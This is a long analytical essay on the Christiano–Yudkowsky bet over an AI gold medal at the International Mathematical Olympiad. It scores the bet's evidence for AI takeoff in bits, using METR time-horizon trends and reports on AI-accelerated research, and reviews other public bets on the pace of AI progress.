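Google's result met the conditions on time and complete solutions, if its account of the running time is true. Willison notes that Google's model, like OpenAI's, had no tools or internet access. The coordinators' verdict also removed most of the doubt about marking. This helped Yudkowsky, who needed only one company to succeed, because OpenAI's proofs were harder to read. Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances to himself. A strict jury might have taken a point off them, but Christiano had said that he wouldn't argue over one point.

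The evidence was weakest on whether the companies had finalized their systems before the exam. Brown called OpenAI's result "brand new" and said it used recently developed techniques and had surprised many people inside the company. Neither announcement gave the number of runs or showed when the developers had chosen the final settings. But both companies published within the week for which Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt, OpenAI three days after the second exam and Google five. His terms allowed a company to qualify on its word, and two rival companies reported the same score using somewhat different methods.

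One commenter on Christiano's 2022 post thought that OpenAI's announcement came close to winning the bet for Yudkowsky but did not yet meet its standard. Another thought that it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. A later commenter wrote that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

### The hardest problem

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the outcome of the bet as less than clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. But his 4% prediction about the hardest problem was separate from the bet. Readers can still check that prediction using his 2022 rule, which defines the hardest problem as problem 6 unless it is geometry, or unless it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics.

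In 2022, problem 6 counted as the hardest because it was a combinatorics problem, about paths of increasing numbers on a square board. In 2023, problem 6 was geometry, so problem 3 counted as the hardest instead. No developer announced an AI that had solved either problem under contest conditions, and no AI had reached gold when Epoch AI wrote *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* shortly before the 2025 contest.

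The rule mattered in 2024. Problem 6 was a functional equation, in which the unknown is a function, so it counted as algebra. Problem 3 was combinatorics, about a sequence in which each term eventually counts how often the previous term has appeared. This made problem 3 the hardest under the rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which Google DeepMind described as the hardest in the competition because only five contestants had solved it. One trader on Manifold thought the system had arguably been lucky to get a functional equation as problem 6.

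If Christiano had chosen the hardest problem by the students' scores, his prediction would have held in 2024 only because of the time limit. Luong and Lockhart say the computation that year took two to three days.

In 2025, problem 6 was again a combinatorics problem. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid so that exactly one square stays uncovered in every row and column. Neither company's model solved it, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged it much harder than anything an AI had solved before.

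Christiano therefore lost on gold, but the event he had given less than a 4% chance did not happen. He deserves only a little credit for the second prediction. Someone who had given that event a 20% chance would have given the actual outcome 80%, against Christiano's 96%. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, or about a quarter of a bit. The juror who had told him in 2022 that gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem was right about which would come first.

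AI solved the hardest problem in July 2026, a year after the bet's last contest. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect AI score at an Olympiad. Huawei announced full marks for its own system that week. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores, according to GMA Network.

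## How much did the Olympiad result show, and did it show anything about takeoff?

The gold medal was a modest one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano, and less if their quick guesses had little to do with their theories. It is even weaker evidence about takeoff, because a yes-or-no test held once a year can show when an advance happened but not whether it was gradual.

### What one bit is worth

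A gold has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds an observer should give to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Someone who trusted both men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky two to one, while someone who began at ten to one for Christiano should still favour him five to one. Without a gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of about 1.09.

Likelihood ratios from independent bets multiply, so five wins that each double the odds would multiply them by 32, enough to take even odds past 20 to 1. Four wins would multiply them by only 16. But Yudkowsky could not expect five wins in a row, since he would lose 84% of such bets by his own estimate. A win shifts the odds 1 bit toward him, and a loss shifts them 0.131 bits toward Christiano. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, each bet would shift the odds toward him by an average of 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131,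 or about 0.05 bits. If Christiano's 8% was right, the average shift toward Christiano would be slightly smaller. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, so it would take roughly a hundred such bets. Christiano wrote in 2022 that these updates are slow going and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

He had worked this out for a set of eight such bets in November 2021, when his own probability was 4% and he took Yudkowsky's to be 12%. If none of the events happened, he would come out ahead by a factor of two. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would be ahead by a factor of about 1.5 (the exact figure is 1.6). A forecaster who expects few surprises therefore gains credit slowly and can lose it all on one event.

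Christiano, who did not invent this way of keeping score, explained that it matches what would happen if he and Yudkowsky were Kelly-betting their credit on a prediction market. Kelly betting is a rule for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. On a yes-or-no question in a market without fees, it amounts to splitting all of one's wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities one assigns them.

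Suppose each man starts with 100 credits. Yudkowsky puts 16 on a gold and 84 against it, while Christiano puts 8 on a gold and 92 against it. They then split the pool of 200 in proportion to how much each put on the outcome that occurred.

| | Before | After a gold | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 100 | 133 | 95 |
| Christiano | 100 | 67 | 105 |

Together they have staked 24 of the 200 credits on a gold, so the market price is 12%, the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. A gold multiplies each man's wealth by his own probability divided by that price, which is 16/12 for Yudkowsky and 8/12 for Christiano. Bayes' rule updates belief in a theory the same way, multiplying it by the probability the theory gave the outcome and dividing by the weighted average of that probability across all the theories. So if each bettor's share of the money before the event matches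 how strongly an observer believes his theory, his share afterwards matches how strongly the observer should believe it now.

The commenter who set up the Manifold market checked this with play money. He gave each man 1,000 and had Christiano risk 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold would leave Yudkowsky with twice as much as Christiano, and no gold would leave Christiano ahead by 1.08 to 1. The exact rule gives 1.10 to 1. The figures differ because the commenter's odds of 9 to 1 imply a 10% chance of gold, while the rule uses 12%.

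By this measure, the gold also puts Yudkowsky behind bolder forecasters. A commenter who put the chance at 30% in 2022 gains nearly a bit on him. Asked for the reasoning, the commenter said it was "just an intuition". The trader who pushed Manifold's price down left it at 40%, and anyone who agreed with that price gains 1.3 bits on Yudkowsky. So Yudkowsky scores better than Christiano on this question, but some people with no theory of takeoff score better than both.

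### How closely did the guesses follow the theories?

Yudkowsky arrived at 16% by doubling a public forecast, and Christiano had thought about the question for a few hours before giving 8%, so these numbers may not reflect their theories of AI, as the calculation so far assumes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they do, and that otherwise neither theory bears on the Olympiad, so that the probability of a gold is 12% under both. The probability is then 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12% = 13% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11% under Christiano's. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 13/11, or about 1.18, which is a quarter of a bit. At that ratio, it would take eighteen wins in a row to pass 20 to 1.

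One in four is only an example. The commenter who thought Yudkowsky deserved a factor of 1.05 would be right if the chance were about 7%.

The history of Christiano's estimate is a reason to discount the result heavily as evidence about takeoff. He raised the estimate from 4% to 8% after looking through old exam papers, which had no bearing on how AI will transform the world. If he had left it at 4%, the gold would have given Yudkowsky a ratio of four, or two bits instead of one, so looking through the papers changed the score by as much as the contest did.

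### What Christiano had promised to conclude

Christiano nevertheless expected a gold to change his mind about takeoff. He wrote that his probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25% to 40%. He would take a gold as evidence that the pace of AI depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on slow, smooth scaling, in which case an ability can appear quickly once people decide to work on it. He would also suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general.

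These numbers imply something about how he connected the two events. Going from 30% to 50% means going from odds of 3 to 7 to even odds, which takes a likelihood ratio of 7/3. He must therefore have thought a gold 7/3 times as likely in worlds heading for a hard takeoff as in the others. His overall probability of a gold was 8%, so if *h* is the probability of a gold given a hard takeoff and *s* the probability otherwise:

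- 0.3*h* + 0.7*s* = 8%
- *h* = (7/3)*s*

Solving the equations gives about 13% for *h* and 6% for *s*. Four years without a gold would then have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%. He never mentioned the 28%, but it follows from his other numbers, because a forecaster who would raise his estimate after one result has to lower it after the opposite result. The same calculation for transformative AI puts the chance of a gold at about 13% if such AI arrives by 2040 and 6% if it doesn't. No gold would have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 24%.

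A ratio of 7/3 is 1.2 bits, so the gold was to do slightly more for the idea of a hard takeoff than for Yudkowsky as a forecaster. This fits badly with the rest of what Christiano wrote. He called the bet mostly a "brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he listed larger questions on which it would have little bearing:

- Deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky seemed to be optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving.
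- Trend extrapolation, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.
- Whether heavy investment in economically important AI comes before the great transition, because theorem proving isn't very important economically.

Those are most of the points on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff. An observer who sees only a one-in-four chance that the Olympiad is connected to takeoff as Christiano's numbers imply would raise their estimate from 30% to 35%.

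Christiano had also said in advance how he would respond to roughly what happened. If an AI won gold in some of the four years but not all, and could not solve the hardest problems, he would shift his view in the same direction but somewhat less, though he gave no number. He confirmed the result on Manifold in 2025, but neither he nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a new probability of hard takeoff in response.

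Much of the evidence had arrived before the contest. On 12 July 2025, three days before it began, Manifold put the chance of a gold at about 45%, after the silver-level score of 2024 and the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Someone who adopted all of Christiano's 2022 numbers and the market's 45% would already have put the chance of hard takeoff at about 38%, and the medal would have raised it by only twelve more points, to about 50%.

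### A jump, a trend or an easy paper?

After the announcements, some people saw a sudden leap, others saw the continuation of a trend, and others thought the result reflected that year's exam more than AI. These interpretations have different implications for takeoff, and we cannot tell from the bet which is right.

The main evidence for a leap is how many people were surprised. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, recalls that Noam Brown asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win gold. Wei thought 2025 was really unlikely. In 2021, as a doctoral student, he had predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. Brown said Wei's method came from a research idea that few people had believed in. This sounds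 like the missing trick that Yudkowsky suspected in 2021.

People can be surprised by a perfectly smooth process if they never measured it, so surprise at the result doesn't show that progress was sudden. Most of the change in forecasts also came years before the contest. According to a tally that circulated online after the result, the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The date moved fourteen years earlier in the first of those steps, but only one year earlier in the last year before the contest. Several people had also bet on a gold and won, including one who staked $500 at even odds in early 2023 that it would happen by 2026.

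Google reached the same score in the same week with a somewhat different method. This suggests that the field as a whole had advanced far enough for several approaches to work. If a single clever idea had produced the leap, one company would more likely have had it to itself for a while.

Wei described the result as one step in a progression. In the announcement, which *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, he ranked benchmarks by how long their problems take top humans, with each taking ten times as long as the one before: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME (an American qualifying exam), and 100 minutes for the Olympiad.

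METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had been measuring something similar on software tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 90 minutes by mid-July, and at the faster pace of 2025, about 110. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the gold came at about the time the trend would suggest. The machines' Olympiad scores also rose evenly, from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, although the systems behind them were very different and 42 is the maximum score.

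There are good reasons not to rely on this match. METR first published its curve in March 2025, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could not have used it when they made their predictions. METR's tasks were in software, and the Olympiad models were unreleased systems that it had not measured. Human working time is also a crude guide to how hard a task is for a model. Neither model solved problem 6, although contestants had as much time for it as for the others.

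That last point is central to the sceptical reading, which Greg Burnham set out before the contest in his preview for Epoch AI. He called medals a "fickle metric" because the cut-off for gold depends only on how the students do. If an exam is hard for teenagers but easy for machines, a machine's gold means little, and in another year a better machine might get only silver. Burnham wanted to know whether an AI could solve a problem that needs creativity, and he thought readers could find out only by reading the solutions.

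Burnham's example was AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 in 2024. AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly and produced a long case-by-case argument, whereas a student would prove one abstract property of the unknown function after another until the answer followed. None of the seven solutions in the official marking guide looked like AlphaProof's. Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would consider this approach a dead end for more interesting problems.

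He therefore gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025 but only a 5% chance of doing something impressively creative. Nearly all of the 70% came from the possibility that this kind of grinding would be enough for gold on that year's exam. He was more cautious about language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. A model that solves five of the six problems must solve at least one of those two, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of the five-problem scores that two companies announced a few days later.

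Burnham was still fairly happy with his predictions afterwards, though he admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve so much at proofs so soon. Problem 3 was unusually easy, as more than 15% of the students solved it, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. His forecast had the same flaw as Christiano's rule for the hardest problem, because both men judged a problem's difficulty by its number.

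Epoch AI concluded after the contest that the spread of difficulty had limited what anyone could learn. Language models already on sale could sometimes solve the medium problems, and the experimental models failed on the one very hard problem, which left little room for visible progress. Systems of quite different strength would therefore all score 35. The scores didn't even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, whose best result was on a problem far harder than the five the experimental models solved.

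The sceptics are right about the score, but the kind of system that earned it matters more. Christiano had written down the bet in response to a theorem prover, and he was cautious about what it would show because theorem proving was a small field with little money in it. The winning systems were language models writing ordinary prose. Wei said that OpenAI had used general-purpose methods, and one of his colleagues said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. One commenter observed that a gold from an AlphaProof-like system and a gold from a language model were separate forecasts, and that people who had predicted one should not take credit for the other.

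If OpenAI's description is accurate, the result is better evidence that powerful AI will arrive soon than a gold medal won by a theorem prover would have been, because the same methods should help with other tasks. The critic Gary Marcus noted that nobody outside the company had yet seen direct evidence that the methods were this general.

It is less clear which side of the takeoff debate the Olympiad result helps. Christiano expects progress to be continuous in the most crowded and best-funded parts of AI, and by 2025 language models were the most crowded and best-funded of all. His reason for setting the question of continuity aside therefore no longer applied. But the Olympiad doesn't provide the repeated measurements needed to tell whether progress in language models was continuous.

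### Fast progress and sudden progress

After the bet resolved, a commenter on Christiano's post admitted he had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement. He thought people had conflated slow timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. A gold medal by 2025 is evidence against slow timelines, but it is little evidence for or against a smooth takeoff.

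Suppose AI time horizons grow from one hour to ten in a year. They could double every 3.6 months, with each new model a little better than the last, or they could stay at one hour for eleven months until a single release raises them to ten. A yearly exam that requires a horizon of at least five hours would give the same result either way, but only the gradual path would give people a series of weaker systems to learn from.

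The pace in that example is real. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if they doubled every seven months.

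Progress sped up in stages. A month after the Olympiad, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to then. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a great expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, might bring an eight-hour horizon by that point. Companies did expand it, and progress became perhaps 50% faster, but without any very large jumps, although many people that summer took the Olympiad result for one.

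*METR Time Horizons* already put growth at ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computation and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's figure for November 2026 is still ten times a year.

A bend like this can quickly make an extrapolated forecast seem too low, as happened to Ajeya Cotra, who had joined Christiano in his chats with Yudkowsky and now works at METR. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 to allow for a faster pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 27 hours in METR's November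 report are close to her original guess, but the tasks have changed, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, which was estimated at five hours. The old trend would put Opus 4.6 at about 6.4 hours and the new one at about 8. Its estimate was 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data fit the old trend, the new trend or a large jump above both. Tests with few very long tasks cannot show which of these is right, and the question of takeoff depends on the answer.

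*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that METR's estimate of the doubling time is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR had treated the human completion times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in them, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. He could not test what happens if the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were also more skilled, which could change the doubling time as well.

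Measuring difficulty by human time is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to see how difficulty for AIs rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improves at a constant rate would seem to advance very quickly through the easier range and then slow down. If mathematics has similar ranges, the equal steps on Wei's ladder may not be equal in difficulty either.

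Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that some trends would break upward, without claiming to know which, and this one did. But the change was a steeper slope over about two years and many models. It may also have been greater in some subjects than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, on which models work without external tools, showed no clear acceleration, although there was too little early data to rule one out.

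In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam doubts that even the software curve describes real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, and he finds that the gap is growing. AI could therefore improve quickly on clean tasks while what it does for the companies that build it changes much more slowly.

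For takeoff, the most important change of that kind is AI speeding up AI research, and the companies' accounts of it differ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company that makes the Claude models. Its main conclusion, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought that much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

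In the same month, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI now does some parts of the work. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and more investment by the company. A model can therefore be ahead of schedule without AI having sped up AI research.

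In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson says the Anthropic findings shifted him strongly towards expecting AI to automate its own research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. An explosion needs a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research even if the company has no more computers for experiments, and more research produces better models.

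Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe. On the second, a doubling of speed without a matching increase in computers rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping at all. The shortage could still limit progress later, which he always thought more plausible. He changed his mind only a little about the third. Even if the loop never takes off, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

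The Anthropic findings also bear on Yudkowsky's guess in 2021 that mediocre self-improvement would come only about a month before great self-improvement. If METR's estimate is right, AI has been speeding up AI research moderately for about a year, and great self-improvement hasn't arrived. This favours Christiano and concerns takeoff far more directly than the Olympiad result does. But neither man defined "mediocre", the low end of METR's range is a speed-up of only 1.3, and neither man gave a probability at the time, so nobody can calculate how many bits of evidence this provides.

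## How have bets against fast AI progress fared?

People who bet against fast AI progress have lost four of the six bets below, and some conceded years before the deadline. The other two bets are still open, and the sceptic in one of them has said he will probably lose. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu appear on both sides because each first bet against rapid progress and later bet on it. Two people accepted their joint 2022 offer, so it takes up two rows of the table.

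| Sceptic | Opponent | Stakes (sceptic / opponent) | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Tomás B. | $500 / $500 | 2022 | January 2026 | Conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Nathan Helm-Burger | $500 / $1,500 | 2022 | January 2030 | Conceded in 2023 |
| Vitor | Scott Alexander | $100 / $100 | June 2022 | June 2025 | Lost |
| Bryan Caplan | Matthew Barnett | $500 / $500 | January 2023 | January 2029 | Open |
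| Michael Vassar | A writer on LessWrong | $500 / $500 | Early 2023 | 2026 | Lost in 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | Miles Brundage | $2,000 / $20,000 | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Daniel Litt | Tamay Besiroglu | $750 / $250 | March 2025 | March 2030 | Conceded in August 2026 |

### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by the deadline. The forecasting page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

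- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.
- A company trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices.
- An AI scores above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator.
- An AI scores above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- An AI wins gold under the IMO Grand Challenge, on problems that were not in its training data.
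- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the cabinet at close to human speed, without breaking anything.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The sceptic would lose if two or more of the seven milestones happened, which was more likely than it sounds. If the milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening by 2026, two or more would happen about half the time, and even odds would be fair. On the terms for 2030, the break-even chance was about 34% per milestone. One reader pointed out in Barnett's defence that the milestones were not independent, since general progress in AI helps with several at once. That makes it more likely that nearly all of them fail together, which favours the sceptic. But Barnett already thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, and took it because he estimated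 that the odds still gave him a profit on average.

Barnett had based his opinion of the MATH benchmark on what other people said about it, including its creators, who called it difficult. The best published score was 6.9%. Then, in June 2022, a Google model called Minerva scored above 50%, and Barnett read the problems himself. Many only required putting numbers into a formula. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, and the benchmark's creators had not trained anything larger on it. Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning by 2026 and 25% by 2030. Because he had learned more about the benchmark than about AI, he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years.

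Barnett later admitted that past trends had already pointed to a loss, and he was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet against him. His admission is the best evidence in any of these bets for extrapolating trends over relying on a general sense of difficulty, because it comes from the loser and concerns benchmarks that anyone could have looked up in April 2022.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he hadn't lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but the milestone required more than 80% on each subject. He thought he would very probably lose, though, and that any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both men paid.

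By 1 January 2026 an AI had won gold at the Olympiad and leading models scored above 90% on samples of MATH, so the two would almost certainly have lost anyway. A strict judge could have objected to both milestones, because the Grand Challenge required an open-source release and researchers had found signs that MATH problems had leaked into training data, which counted as cheating under the terms of the bet. Since both men had paid, nobody had to rule on these objections or on the other five milestones.

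The result is evidence against long timelines, but Barnett did not intend the bet to test which of the two views of takeoff is right. He chose benchmarks partly because he thought people on both sides expected AI to do well on them before AGI arrived.

### An economist's midterms

By the time Barnett conceded, he was already betting on fast progress against Caplan. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that this bet came about after Alex Tabarrok told Caplan that existing AIs could beat most of their economics students. Caplan gave ChatGPT his midterm, and its D strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts were picking out the best results. Barnett saw the D as a sign of progress, because ten years earlier a program could rarely have written a coherent answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan's reaction to dismissing a chess-playing horse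 because it wins only three games in ten.

Caplan agreed to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok or another agreed economist, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an older one.

Barnett separately gave GPT-4 the first exam and tried to copy Caplan's strict marking. He gave it 66, while Caplan gave it 73. Barnett's mark was only six points above the cut-off for an A, so he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could have won him the bet. Caplan at first suspected that his own blog post had got into the training data. Caplan's *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes a second test, using an exam for a new course that no model could have seen. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in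 the class.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of the six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI would have about an 11% chance (7/64) of getting at least five, so a bet at even odds strongly favored him on that forecast. After GPT-4's first A, he gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning, which means his implied odds on the AI had risen roughly fiftyfold or more in three months.

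"Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. One of his readers had explained that a forecaster who applies a 95% base rate of failure to every new technology will always predict failure and be right 95% of the time, but will miss every technology that transforms the world until the transformation is obvious to everyone.

Caplan did not concede, because he might still win by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. He seems not to have conceded since, though in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) accepts that AI has developed much faster than most people expected. His chance of winning may depend on his own marking. On the new midterm, he deducted five of the fifteen points for GPT-4's answer about a universal basic income, partly because the answer left out that the point of an experiment was to convince believers that the policy was misguided.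 One reader complained that he was deducting points for political disagreement.

### Pictures that match their descriptions

In June 2022 the best image generators could draw all the things in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected this problem to disappear within a few months. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought solving it would require an internal model of the world and might be as hard as building general intelligence. He also reminded Alexander that Alexander's predictions two years earlier had been for language models far larger than any that existed by then.

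They agreed on five descriptions, including a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five descriptions had an image that was right in every detail. If the bettors disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would decide.

After three months, Alexander announced that he had won. He thought Google's Imagen had got three descriptions right, although its pictures showed robots because it didn't generate people. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff judge the images. They accepted only one, of a cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

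Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows the scores over the three years:

| Date | Model | Descriptions right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern |

Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious with Chen when he ruled that DALL-E 3 was one picture short of winning. GPT-4o's result was much harder to dispute, because it got every description right on the first try. Gwern's only remark on the details was that he was willing to call the basketball red, given the picture's yellow tint.

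Alexander won the bet, but the problem took between two and a half and three years to solve by the standard they had agreed, far longer than the few months he had guessed. Vitor was right that it was harder than it looked, though he had expected it to take much more than three years. Alexander thinks the result supports his view that understanding is pattern-matching at a deeper level. The evidence for that view is weaker, because GPT-4o still made mistakes when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specific headline, and a raven holding a key.

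Unlike the Olympiad, this test measured the same ability several times, and the results rose gradually. However, the scale was coarse, with only five descriptions, and the judges changed.

### The $500 Olympiad bet

Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky founded, bet $500 at even odds that no AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. His opponent on LessWrong thought that language models had good intuition for single steps of reasoning and lacked only a good way to search through combinations of steps. The terms followed a Metaculus question that required an AI to take the latest exam, so it could not have trained on the answers. The two bettors dropped the open-source condition, as Christiano and Yudkowsky had done, and chose the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute.

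After Google DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024, Vassar's opponent thought he was very likely to win, and the two gold-level scores of July 2025 decided the bet. He had made it with a bigger claim in mind, that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Several readers had replied that mathematics might be a special case, because a program can check its own proofs and learn by practising against itself. One of them agreed that machines would soon be very good at mathematics but expected them to be incompetent at most real-world tasks, a disagreement that winning $500 from Vassar did not settle.

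### Research mathematics

Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, tried to set a much harder test. In March 2025 he posted a thread mocking inflated claims about AI, and in the discussion he said that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research in the next couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet. Litt offered him 3 to 1, so Besiroglu would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding by March 2030.

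Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the terms of the bet. The AI had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, was publishing in 2025. It would work without detailed guidance and could use $100,000 of computation per paper, a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it. Litt would judge, and he intended to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases. One good paper would not be enough, because they were betting on a repeatable ability. But Litt said that an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis by itself would probably settle the bet.

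Litt lost that confidence within a year. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from unpublished papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's seemed correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Litt said this was better than he had expected, but complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

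In February he wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying that he had been slowly shortening his timelines for a year, and had also misjudged what existing models could do. Misjudging current capabilities is a different mistake from misjudging the rate of progress, and a trend line wouldn't have corrected it if the line started from the same wrong estimate.

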